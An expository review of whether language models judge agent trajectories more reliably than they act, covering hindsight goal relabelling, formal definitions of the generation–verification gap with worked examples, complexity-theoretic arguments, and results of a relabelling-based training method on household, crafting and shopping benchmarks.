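# Is judging an action sequence easier for language models than producing one? The evidence for a generation–verification gap

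## The hypothesis and how a gap is measured

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts over several steps in an environment such as a website, a code repository, a set of software tools or a simulated house. At each step, it takes an action and observes the result before choosing the next action. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with actions and observations in order. Developers often lack a program that can tell a failed trajectory from a successful one, so they have a language model judge instead. They use its verdicts to decide which trajectories enter the training data, what reward the agent receives in training, or which of several attempts a user receives.

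This practice rests on the hypothesis that a model can tell what a sequence of actions achieved more reliably than it can choose actions that achieve a given goal. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) state the general version, that correct solutions are hard to generate and relatively easy to verify, and extend it from mathematics and games to "goal-based agentic tasks", though their own experiments covered only mathematics. Researchers usually call the difference in difficulty the generation–verification gap. They use the term loosely for the intuition and strictly for several measurable quantities, which can have quite different values for the same model.

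### One attempt, four tasks

*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such an attempt. It takes place in ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents can explore through text, introduced in *ALFWorld* (2020). The agent is told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. The opening text lists the objects in view, including a row of numbered cabinets and a toaster. The agent goes to the microwave and finds it closed. Later it takes a mug from the coffee machine and puts it in the fridge, but it never puts a cooled cup in a cabinet.

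Each observation shows the agent only a small part of the house, and a closed microwave hides whatever is inside. This condition is called partial observation. In Li and colleagues' formal description, the environment has a full state at step t, and the agent receives an observation that reveals only part of that state. The agent's action changes the state by rules the agent does not know, called the environment dynamics.

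Four different tasks arise from an attempt like this one.

An agent chooses each action based on the instruction, the history so far and the latest observation. An agent reaching for a mug, for example, has no record yet of what will follow. The harm from a poor choice may also become apparent only many steps later.

Verifying means deciding whether the finished trajectory fulfilled the instruction. Here the right verdict is "no". The verifier (or judge) can read the observation that followed every action, so it doesn't have to predict what each action will do. It still needs to know what counts as fulfilling the instruction. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists separate ALFWorld commands for putting an object somewhere and for cooling it, so the verifier has to work out whether a mug that merely sits in a fridge counts as cooled. It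 also has to work out whether a mug counts as a cup.

In relabelling, a model ignores the instruction and identifies which goals the trajectory reached. In the example, the relabelling model answers that the agent put a mug in a fridge. It can also name several goals, or none. Two measures of the quality of these answers are precision, the share of named goals that the agent reached, and recall, the share of reached goals that the model named. If the model had answered both "put a mug in a fridge" and "cool a mug", and only the first counted as reached, its precision would be 50% and its recall 100%. Relabelling requires more than verifying because a judge that sees mostly failures can score well by answering "no" every time, whereas a relabelling model must produce a true description.

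Choosing among attempts means picking one of several trajectories for the same instruction, which requires only a ranking. A judge that overrates every attempt will still pick well if it rates the successful ones above the rest. No choice helps if every attempt failed, so the upper limit is the success rate of an oracle, a perfect verifier that picks a successful attempt whenever there is one.

Li and colleagues state that they assume relabelling is easier than acting, because it happens after the trajectory is complete and so requires no prediction of the environment dynamics. That is a real advantage, but the relabelling model still has only partial observations. It reads the same text that the agent received, plus one final observation, so if an action had an effect that no observation mentions, the model has no more evidence of it than the agent did.

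### Where relabelling comes from

Goal relabelling is older than language-model agents. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, trace the idea of learning about every goal from each step of experience to Kaelbling's 1993 work. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI developed the version that became widely used, described in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. They were training simulated robot arms by reinforcement learning, which uses trial, error and reward. Their agents received a signal only on reaching the goal, so an agent that never reached it had almost nothing to learn from.

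The paper's example is a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns only that these movements did not score, but one could also conclude that they would have scored if the net had been further to the right. So the method stores each step of an episode once with the original goal and again with a goal that the episode did reach, which makes the failed attempt a success for that second goal. This is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the environment responds to them, so moving the net would not change how the puck slides.

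A toy problem shows how much this can matter. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a target. Beyond about 40 bits, an agent that explores at random will in practice never receive any other reward. Deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm, solved the problem up to 13 bits on its own and easily solved it up to 50 bits with hindsight replay.

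In that work, relabelling takes no effort and is always correct, because Andrychowicz and colleagues assume a known mapping from states to goals under which every state satisfies the goal it maps to. For the row of bits, the goal is the final row, and for the robot arm, it is the place where the object ended up. The result is good evidence that correct relabels help an agent learn, but not that a language model can supply them.

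The mapping also fails for the goals people usually care about. As Matthews and colleagues point out, many different states would satisfy "fold the laundry", and one state may satisfy several goals at once. Language-model agents also observe only part of the state, so they can't look the goal up from the full state. Li and colleagues have a model infer the goals from several observations, and they collect every goal reached along the way, even in attempts that also fulfil the instruction. Relabelling thus changed from a lookup to a judgement, which can be wrong, and only then did it make sense to ask whether relabelling is easier than acting.

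### Three meanings of "easier"

Most claims about agents concern accuracy, namely that the model gives correct verdicts more often than it completes tasks. A worked example later in the report shows why this is hard to test.

"Easier" can also mean less computation. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the examples of a sudoku, which takes many trials to solve but moments to check, and a website such as Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. The saving is obvious for a short program that checks a sudoku grid, but less so for a language model that has to read a long trajectory. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, note that verification can account for most of the computation used in running a model, because each verifier must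 process the problem and every candidate response. Beating a simple majority vote among the answers can take 10 to 128 times the computation per query.

The saving also depends on what the verifier has to produce. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs that check whether an agent task has been done. Such a program has to accept every valid solution, whereas a solver needs to find only one. If the task is to put a cup in a cabinet, any of the cabinets may do, and there are a great many routes to each. Judging one given trajectory is less work than writing down in advance what all good trajectories have in common.

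The last meaning of "easier" is that learning to judge takes less training data than learning to produce. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a maze. To recognise a good route, a model needs some examples of routes that reach the goal without passing through a wall, rated above everything else, whereas learning to walk the maze from any starting point requires examples that establish the best direction at every cell.

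Even when verifying an answer takes fewer operations than producing one, a particular model may not verify well. Checking a sudoku solution takes little computation, yet *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the models tested gained nothing from checking their own sudoku solutions.

### The gap as a formula

Song and colleagues replaced the loose idea with a measurable quantity, which is how much a model's outputs improve when a verifier's verdicts are used to filter or reweight them.

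- x is a prompt, and μ is the distribution of prompts that makes up the task. For an agent, x is an instruction together with a starting situation.
- f is the generator, and f(y | x) is the probability that it produces the response y to the prompt x. For an agent, y is a whole trajectory.
- u(x, y) is the true utility of the response, a number between U_min and U_max. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, U_max is 1.
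- J(f) is the average of u over prompts from μ and responses from f. With utilities of 0 and 1, it is the success rate.
- g is the verifier. It has no access to u and gives a score û(x, y) in its place.
- w is a function that turns this score into a weight of zero or more.

The verdicts produce a new, reweighted generator f′:

f′(y | x) = f(y | x) · w(û(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. The generation–verification gap is then

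gap(f, g) = J(f′) − J(f)

In the simplest case, filtering, the weight is 1 if the score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so f′ describes only the responses that remain.

The generator and the verifier may be the same model or two different ones. If a large model judges a small model's attempts, a positive gap may show only that the large model is more capable. The relevant measure of whether a model judges better than it acts is therefore gap(f, f), where model f is both generator and verifier.

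An absolute gain is also hard to compare across generators. Song and colleagues give the case of a generator that is already right 99% of the time. No verifier can add more than one point, and the few errors left are probably subtle ones. They therefore define a relative gap as well. Write J(f, x) for the average utility on a single prompt x. Then

relative gap(f, g) = average over x of [J(f′, x) − J(f, x)] / [U_max − J(f, x)]

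This is the gain on each prompt as a share of the largest gain possible there.

### A worked example

For example, an agent might fulfil a single instruction in 40% of its attempts, and a verifier might accept 90% of the successful attempts and 30% of the failed ones. In 1,000 attempts, the verifier would accept 360 of the 400 successes and 180 of the 600 failures. Successes would then make up 360 of the 540 accepted attempts, or 66.7%. The gap is the difference between this and the agent's 40% success rate, or 26.7 points. A verifier could add at most 60 points, so the relative gap is 26.7/60, or 44%.

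If the same verifier judges 1,000 attempts by an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, it accepts 810 of the 900 successes and 30 of the 100 failures, so 96.4% of the accepted attempts are successes. The gap shrinks to 6.4 points, even though the verifier accepts successes and failures at the same rates as before.

| Per 1,000 attempts | 40% agent | 90% agent |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 360 of 400 | 810 of 900 |
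| Failures accepted | 180 of 600 | 30 of 100 |
| Success rate after filtering | 66.7% | 96.4% |
| Gap | 26.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Relative gap | 44% | 64% |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 78% | 88% |
| Accuracy of always answering "success" | 40% | 90% |

The gap follows from Bayes' rule. This verifier is three times as likely to accept a success as a failure, so filtering multiplies the odds of success by three, from 2:3 to 2:1 for the weaker agent and from 9:1 to 27:1 for the stronger. In general, if p is the agent's success rate, T the share of successes accepted and F the share of failures accepted, the gap equals p(1 − p)(T − F) / (pT + (1 − p)F). It is positive whenever T is even slightly larger than F. For example, a verifier that accepts 55% of successes and 50% of failures still raises the 40% agent's success rate by 2.3 points. A positive gap therefore shows that the verdicts carry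 some information, but how much depends on the gap's size.

The relative gap rises from 44% to 64% in the table because the example holds the verifier's two error rates fixed, but they are unlikely to stay fixed in practice. If a stronger agent's remaining failures are harder to spot, F rises with the agent's skill and the gain shrinks further.

The success rate after filtering is the precision of the verifier's positive verdicts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses precision minus the solver's accuracy, which it calls "verifier gain". This equals the gap under filtering for a single prompt, but the two can differ over many prompts. Suppose an agent always succeeds at one task and always fails at another, and a perfect verifier judges all its attempts together. The verifier accepts only successes, so precision is 100% against a success rate of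 50%, an apparent gain of 50 points, even though filtering has not improved the success rate on either task. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by reweighting within each prompt. They also state that a verifier can improve on the attempts at a prompt only if those attempts vary in quality.

Other papers use the same name for different quantities. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) made an early, similar comparison between an average answer and the one that a discriminator (a model that rates answers) picked as the best of N. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, use much the same measure for creative writing, subtracting the quality of a single response from the quality of the response that a model picks from N of its own. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measure something close to the opposite. They subtract the success rate of the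 attempt the verifier selects from the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct, so a large gap means a bad verifier.

If the agent with a 40% success rate makes two attempts, at least one succeeds 64% of the time. If the verifier then picks the attempt it accepts, or one at random when it accepts both or neither, the picked attempt succeeds 54.4% of the time.

| Definition | Verifier of the example | Perfect verifier | Useless verifier |
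|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues: after filtering, minus before | 26.7 | 60 | 0 |
| Motwani and colleagues: pick from two, minus a single attempt | 14.4 | 24 | 0 |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues: best possible from two, minus the pick | 9.6 | 0 | 24 |

Filtering gives the largest figure because it assumes the agent can keep trying until the verifier accepts an attempt. Retrying is harmless in a simulated kitchen but can do harm when an action buys a ticket or deletes a file.

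### Accuracy and base rates

Comparing the model's success rate at the task with the accuracy of its verdicts is simpler than computing the gap, but it can mislead. In the worked example, the verdicts are right in 78% of cases for the 40% agent (360 accepted successes and 420 rejected failures out of 1,000) and in 88% for the 90% agent, yet the benefit of filtering is three quarters smaller for the 90% agent. For that agent, a judge that always answered "success" without reading anything would be right 90% of the time, more often than the verifier, but filtering by its verdicts would add no benefit.

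The cause is the base rate, the share of attempts that succeed before anyone judges them. Accuracy depends on both the verifier's skill and the base rate, so when most attempts succeed or most fail, a verifier can score well by always giving the same verdict. Lu and colleagues studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that the accuracy of a verifier's verdicts does not reliably predict how much the verifier improves a solver. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* adds that, over a mixed set of questions, a judge can also score well merely by recognising which questions are hard, even if it cannot tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question.

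Some measures of the verifier alone avoid this problem. Yin and colleagues add the percentage of valid solutions accepted to the percentage of invalid ones rejected, then subtract 100. A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. The verifier in the example scores 60 with either agent. In their test, the checking programs written by 19 models scored between 10.6 and 62.1.

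A single score doesn't show whether a verifier's errors are false acceptances or false rejections, and which kind matters more depends on the use. When correct solutions are rare and experts will review whatever passes, a false rejection may discard the only correct one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) therefore proposes capping false rejections first, then filtering out as many bad candidates as possible within that cap. For training data the priority is usually the reverse, because a false acceptance trains the agent on a failure labeled as a success, while a false rejection only wastes one attempt.

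None of these scores can be compared directly with a task success rate, because random guessing scores much higher at judging than at acting. A verdict has two possible values, so a coin flip is right half the time, while an agent that picks its actions at random will almost never cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. If a model succeeds in 40% of attempts and judges 78% of them correctly, this does not show that judging is easier for it, since answering "failure" every time would already score 60%. A success rate of 90% and a judging accuracy of 88% do not show that judging is harder, either. In that example, the verdicts reject 70% of the failures, so keeping only the attempts judged successful cuts the failure rate from 10% to 3.6%.

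## Theoretical reasons to expect a gap, and their limits

Researchers have several reasons to expect judging to be easier than acting. One comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. The others concern what a judge gets to read, how errors accumulate over many steps, and how much training data each skill takes. Each reason may apply to a task even if the others don't.

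### Finding a plan and checking one

Classical planning is a branch of AI that uses logic to represent tasks like cooling a cup and putting it in a cabinet. In its standard formalism, STRIPS, a state is a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal facts hold.

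A simple program can check a plan by following the actions in order, confirming that each one's preconditions hold, and seeing whether the last state satisfies the goal (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*). It can do this in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

Finding a plan can be far harder than checking one. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof translates each move of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, into a planning action, so finding a plan amounts to carrying out an arbitrary computation.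 The problem remains PSPACE-complete even when every action has only two preconditions and two effects.

The comparison does not hold when even the shortest plan is exponentially long. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* that a plan can be checked in polynomial time only if its length is polynomial. This exception matters little for language-model agents, since an agent that takes 50 steps leaves a record of only 50 steps.

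More importantly, these results describe the hardest cases. Bylander also identified kinds of planning that are easy, and one of them covers a slightly modified version of the blocks world, a classic puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order. The planner can always put every block on the table and then build the stacks from the bottom up. Cooling a cup and putting it away doesn't seem to require a clever search either, so PSPACE-hardness probably doesn't explain why an agent fails at it.

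Nobody has proved that the hard cases are hard, either. Bylander pointed out in 1994 that even P ≠ PSPACE was unproven. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains NP, so a proof that P ≠ NP would also prove that P ≠ PSPACE. But P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow reviewed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity).

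Conjectures of this kind can turn out to be false. The exponential time hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation has had no practical effect so far, because the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. Fortnow also notes that even if P ≠ NP is true, existing solvers and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about.

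### Algorithms and trained models

These arguments concern the best possible algorithm, which a language model doesn't necessarily run. Stechly and colleagues argue that complexity should be largely irrelevant to a language model's performance, especially if the model works by something like approximate retrieval of its training data. Such a model might recall a familiar plan but be unable to trace an unfamiliar one. They wrote about GPT-4, and newer models that reason at length before answering fit this description less well. Still, a fast checking procedure can exist without a model having learned it.

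*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can fail to learn to check plans. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on plans labeled correct or incorrect. The training plans had 11 to 100 actions, and the test plans had 101 to 200.

In one of their domains, actions add balls of a given color to a bag or remove them. In one version, an action can add a color only if the bag lacks it and remove a color only if the bag contains it. A model can then tell whether red is in the bag by counting how often the plan adds and removes red. Accuracy stayed high on the longer plans. The other version allows redundant actions, such as adding red twice, so counting no longer works and the model has to find the last action that affected red. Accuracy in this version fell as plans grew longer.

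The puzzle Lights Out was harder still. Pressing a light on a 5 × 5 grid switches it and its neighbors on or off, and the goal is to turn off every light. The models' verdicts on plans were no better than chance, although a short program can check any such plan in one pass. In a rewritten version with the same grid and goal, each action's name specifies which of the affected lights are on before the press. The models judged the longer plans in this version perfectly.

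These were small models that gave a verdict without written reasoning, so the result doesn't show that a large model would fail if it wrote down the state after every action. Models could also still succeed in many domains, since Sarrof and colleagues report that for 70% of the domains in a 2023 planning competition track, the standard problem generators produce only the kind of problem that transformers can learn to check. But the result does show that the existence of a fast check doesn't guarantee that a trained model will check well.

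### Reading results instead of predicting them

The rewritten Lights Out was easier because the plan recorded the state, so the model no longer had to work it out. An agent's trajectory helps a judge in much the same way, because it records the observation after each action.

For example, suppose a mug is in one of ten closed cabinets, each equally likely, and the agent may open only one. Even the most skilled agent can't succeed more than 10% of the time. A judge that reads the next observation can see whether the agent found the mug, so it is always right, and the success rate among the attempts it approves is 100%. Neither task requires much computation, so the gap comes entirely from the judge seeing inside the cabinet, which the agent can't do before choosing.

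But if the agent may open all ten cabinets, it always finds the mug and the gap is zero. Hindsight therefore helps little when an agent can look around freely, and most when actions are limited, resource-intensive or impossible to undo.

Hindsight about an environment gives a judge no advantage when a model only writes text. In Swamy and colleagues' formal description of text generation, each action appends a token (a word or part of a word) to what the model has written so far, so the result is known in advance. If a model is better at checking its mathematics than at doing it, the gap must have another cause. A gap measured in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to the gap for agents, which have an extra reason to be worse at acting than at judging but also work with hidden states that don't arise in mathematics.

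The agent also sees the results of its own actions, but only one step at a time. By the time it decides whether to stop, it has seen nearly everything a judge will see. Hindsight therefore gives the judge an advantage over the agent when it was choosing an early action, but almost none when it declares the task finished. Experiments can measure this advantage by showing a model the outcome of an action before it chooses.

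### Errors that compound and errors that agents repair

Suppose a task takes T steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the attempt. If errors are independent, the agent succeeds with probability

p × p × … × p = p^T

An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step completes a 20-step task with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. Over 100 steps, the figure is 0.6%. A judge that can tell from the final state whether the attempt succeeded makes only one decision, so with the same accuracy per decision it is right 95% of the time.

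The formula depends heavily on the assumption that one wrong step is fatal. In a simulated kitchen, an agent that opens the wrong cabinet can open another. If a wrong step changes nothing, and the agent notices the mistake and may try again, it needs 20 correct actions before it reaches its action limit.

| Actions allowed for 20 steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20 | 36% |
| 21 | 72% |
| 22 | 91% |
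| 25 | 99.9% |

Two spare actions remove most of the effect. Real tasks fall between these cases, because an agent can close a cabinet again but can't unsend an email, and it doesn't notice every mistake. If it notices and repairs four errors in five before moving on, its effective reliability per step rises from 95% to 99%, and it completes 82% of the 20-step tasks.

Noticing an error is a form of verification, so a model that judges its own steps well will repair more of its errors. Good judgement can therefore shrink the measured gap, because it raises the model's own success rate and leaves less for a separate judge to add.

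Errors are often not independent, either. An agent that misreads the instruction in 64% of tasks and does everything right in the rest also succeeds 36% of the time, however many steps the tasks take. Here p^T matches the success rate even though the failures don't come from independent errors at each step. A judge that misreads the same instruction will approve those failures.

### Learning to judge from less data

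The maze example comes from Swamy and colleagues' attempt to explain a puzzle in the training of language models.

Developers often train a language model on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Offline methods adjust the model directly to make the preferred responses more likely. Online methods first train a reward model to score responses, then train the language model to write responses that score well. Online methods usually give better results, although they can't add any information about what people prefer. The reward model learns only from the same pairs, and its scores for new responses are guesses based on them.

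Swamy and colleagues first proved that under ideal conditions the detour makes no difference. Write ξ for a whole response, and π for a policy, the rule by which a model picks each token. A reward model r predicts that people will prefer ξ₁ to ξ₂ with probability

σ(r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Every policy also defines a reward model of its own, which is the log-probability that it writes the response:

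r_π(ξ) = Σ log π(a_h | s_h)

Here a_h is the token at position h, and s_h is the text before it. An offline method picks the policy whose r_π best predicts the preferences. An online method fits a reward model r̂ and then picks the policy that maximises

E[r̂(ξ)] + H(π)

which is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. The theorem states that both methods find the same policy if the available reward models are exactly those that the available policies define, and if the optimisation is exact. The reason is that r̂ is then the log-probability of some policy, and the policy that maximises reward plus entropy is that very one. A second theorem extends the result, under a further assumption, to training that keeps the model close to its starting point.

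The experimental results did not match the theorem. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise text, using the same starting model, preference data and optimiser for both methods. For the online method, they drew 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and the worst. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher across the dataset sizes they tried. They tested several existing explanations, but none accounted for the whole difference. For instance, nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped.

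Their own hypothesis is that the reward model is simpler to learn than the policy. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the first stage finds a simple verifier, and the second stage only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple verifier, whereas an offline method has to search among all policies. They support this with the finding that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the language model.

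The hypothesis also predicts that the online method will lose its lead if verifying is no simpler than generating. Swamy and colleagues created this condition in two ways.

- They cut the summaries to two words, so that writing one involves hardly any planning. The online method's lead shrank to about one percentage point at most.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that essentially counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear, in order, in the model's summary. To compute this, a verifier must in effect know the reference summary for each prompt, and anything that knows it could simply write it out. Here the online method gained nothing over the offline one, even though a further round of offline training did improve the score a little, so the models had not reached a ceiling.

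Both results fit the hypothesis, but the ROUGE-L test is more convincing because the two-word result may also reflect that such short summaries leave any method less room to improve. Both tests used only summaries. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger difference on agent tasks but did not test this. Their verifier was also trained on thousands of judgements, so its success does not show that a language model judges well without such training. They also say the advantage should vanish with unlimited data, which would determine the best policy directly.

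Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, reach a similar practical conclusion without assuming that verifying is easier to learn. They compare two ways to fine-tune a model that can write up to H tokens per problem. A verifier-free method trains the model to imitate n correct expert solutions. A verifier-based method uses grades for n of the model's own attempts, with no expert solutions. A solution scores one point for every token from when it becomes correct, so quicker solutions score higher.

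In the worst case, a verifier-free method falls short of the best achievable score by at least an amount proportional to H/√n, while the verifier-based method falls short by at most about H/n. If n grows in step with H, the first shortfall grows like √H and the second stays roughly constant, so the difference widens as the models are allowed to write more. The proof requires that the original model's attempts at a problem vary in score, and that it has a reasonable chance of scoring somewhat above its own average. Setlur and colleagues found that common models meet both conditions, and confirmed the advantage on mathematics problems.

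This is a good reason to use a verifier in training, but it isn't evidence that models judge better than they act, because the grades in the proof may come from a perfect checker. The scoring rule also fits mathematics better than agent tasks. It treats a solution as correct from the moment it first becomes correct, whatever the model writes next, whereas an agent can put the cup in the right cabinet and then take it out again.

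### Facts missing from the record

In Bylander's planning model, the checker is given the complete initial state, every action has a predictable effect, and there are no indirect side effects. The checker can therefore compute the final state without observing it. The judge of a language-model agent usually has none of these advantages.

Suppose an agent is told to clear all mugs out of the kitchen, and it removes every mug it can see but never opens the microwave. The trajectory reads the same whether or not a mug is inside. If 30% of such kitchens have a mug in the microwave, the best possible judge working from that text accepts every one of these attempts and is right 70% of the time. Filtering the attempts doesn't raise their success rate, because the judge can't tell the successes from the failures.

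The agent could have settled the matter by opening the microwave. A judge that works only from the record can't, because it sees only what the agent chose to look at. Here the agent has the advantage, despite the judge's hindsight. A careless agent is more likely to fail and also leaves less evidence of its failure.

The mug example is difficult because "no mugs are left" is a claim about every place in the kitchen, while a single observation can prove that a mug is in the fridge. Requiring an agent to do its task without breaking anything else creates the same difficulty. Edelkamp and colleagues study planning problems in which the goal fixes the value of every fact, so a plan that disturbs anything fails. People almost never spell this out in their instructions, but they often mean something close to it. A user who asks a software agent to fix a bug also expects the rest of the program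 to keep working. One test can show that the bug is gone, but showing that nothing else broke takes tests of everything else, and the trajectory contains only the tests the agent chose to run.

Compounding then puts the judge at a disadvantage. If a state consists of 100 facts and the goal concerns two of them, a judge who must also confirm that nothing else changed has 98 more facts to check. With an independent 99% chance of being right about each, it gets all 98 right only 37% of the time. The agent's job is easier here because it can leave most of those facts unchanged by not acting on them.

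### Achieved goals and intended goals

Relabelling does not show what the agent was trying to achieve, which matters when the instruction is missing or when someone suspects that the agent was pursuing another goal.

For an achieved goal, the evidence is the state of the environment. Either the mug is in the fridge or it isn't, and each candidate goal can be checked separately. An intended goal may not appear among the achieved ones at all, since agents fail. To infer it, one has to weigh how likely the agent would be to behave this way under each possible goal:

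P(goal | trajectory) ∝ P(trajectory | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose an agent puts a mug in the fridge and stops. It may have been told to put a mug in the fridge, in which case it ends this way 90% of the time. Or it may have been told to put a cooled mug in a cabinet and given up halfway, as it does in 20% of such attempts. If the cabinet instruction is ten times as common, the odds in its favor are 10 × 0.2 to 1 × 0.9, so there is a 69% probability that the agent was given that instruction and failed to complete it.

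For a more capable agent that gives up on only 2% of the cabinet tasks, the probability falls to 18%. The trajectory and the list of achieved goals are the same, but the best guess about the agent's intention changes because it depends on how competent the agent is. Judging intentions therefore requires a model of the agent, including its typical mistakes, as well as of the kitchen. Hindsight replay never requires inferring intentions, so high accuracy at relabelling is no evidence that a model can tell what another agent was trying to do.

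## The direct comparison: relabelling against acting on household tasks

Li and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B both relabel a smaller agent's attempts in ALFWorld and act there itself. Of the labels they checked, 90% were correct. When the model acted, it completed 34% of the tasks in familiar rooms and 21% of those in new rooms. They took these results as support for their assumption that "the relabeling task is easier than solving the original task".

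The comparison is a small part of their paper, which mainly introduces a training method called Hindsight Supervised Learning. They produced the labels for that method, and its design determines which attempts and goals the 90% figure covers.

### From attempts to demonstrations

The agent in training is Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters, compared with the larger model's 70 billion. Supervised fine-tuning on more than 3,200 expert demonstrations first makes the agent more likely to choose the expert's actions, and then a training cycle begins.

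1. The agent attempts 18 tasks from the training set.
2. The 70B model reads each attempt and lists every goal the agent reached, including any it reached on the way to fulfilling its instruction. Attempts that reached no goal drop out.
3. For each goal, the method cuts the attempt off at the step that reached it. The 70B model then marks every remaining action as relevant or irrelevant to that goal.
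4. The new demonstrations replace the oldest in a store of 100. The agent trains on a sample from the store together with expert demonstrations.

The relevance marks are there because the agent was pursuing a different goal. An agent told to cool a cup might wash a plate before it puts a mug in the fridge, and a demonstration of "put a mug in a fridge" that included the washing would teach a detour. The method leaves irrelevant actions in the history that the agent reads but masks them in the loss, so that training doesn't make them more probable. For a relabelled demonstration with T actions, the loss is

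L_relabelled = (1/T) · Σ −z_t · log P(a_t | history, new goal)

where a_t is the action at step t, and z_t is 1 if the action is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The full loss mixes this with the ordinary loss on expert demonstrations:

L = 0.3 · L_relabelled + 0.7 · L_expert

Agents reach easy goals by accident more often than hard ones, so an unweighted sample would consist largely of easy goals. Li and colleagues therefore sample each demonstration with a weight of (n/T)^0.8 · n, where n is the number of relevant actions and T is the total number of actions. A demonstration with three relevant actions and no others gets a weight of 3. One with six relevant actions out of ten gets about 4, and one with six out of thirty gets about 1.7.

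### The distance to an expert

Li and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the distance between the trained agent and an ideal expert. The distance, Δ, is the average difference between the action probabilities of the two, taken over the situations the agent gets into. It runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 1. The bound is

Δ ≤ D_expert + C · κ · √(D_relabelled / 2) + C · δ

- D_expert and D_relabelled measure how poorly the agent matches the expert demonstrations and the relabelled ones. Training lowers both.
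- κ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the expert meets any situation more often than the relabelled demonstrations do.
- δ is the average difference between the behaviour in the relabelled demonstrations and the expert's.
- C is 2(T − 1), where T is now the maximum number of steps in an attempt.

Relabelled demonstrations that cover the situations an expert would meet, and show what an expert would do there, help guarantee that the agent is close to the expert. The reweighting is meant to improve coverage, and the masking to reduce δ.

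The bound is very loose as a prediction. ALFWorld attempts can last 40 steps, which makes C equal to 78. A δ of 1.3% then pushes the bound above 1, and Δ can't exceed 1 anyway. The last step of the proof also drops a constant of 1/4. More importantly for the hypothesis, the proof takes the quality of the labels as given. Wrong labels would raise δ, and the proof doesn't limit how many there are, so the theorem is not evidence on whether relabelling is easier than acting.

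### The reported results

Li and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 relabelled demonstrations by hand and found 180 correct, or 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 93%. The model had written instructions but no worked examples.

The acting test used ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes a thought before each action, along with worked examples. The 70B model completed 33.57% of the seen tasks (47 of 140), which are new tasks in rooms from the training set, and 20.90% of the unseen tasks (28 of 134), which take place in new rooms.

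They ran two other benchmarks. In PlanCraft, an agent crafts items by the rules of the game Minecraft, and in WebShop, it buys a product that matches a description from a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates in percent, except for WebShop, which is scored from 0 to 100 with partial credit. For the trained agents, the ALFWorld and WebShop figures are averages over three training runs. The PlanCraft figures come from single runs.

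| Agent | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | PlanCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model acting with ReAct | 33.6 | 20.9 | 59.2 | 48.4 |
| 1B, expert demonstrations only | 79.5 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 62.6 |
| 1B, plus demonstrations synthesised by the 70B model | 80.7 | 79.9 | 64.4 | 61.7 |
| 1B, plus BAGEL | 88.1 | 87.1 | 69.2 | 63.5 |
| 1B, plus its own successes | 69.1 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 62.8 |
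| 1B, plus Hindsight Supervised Learning | 93.6 | 96.3 | 75.1 | 66.5 |
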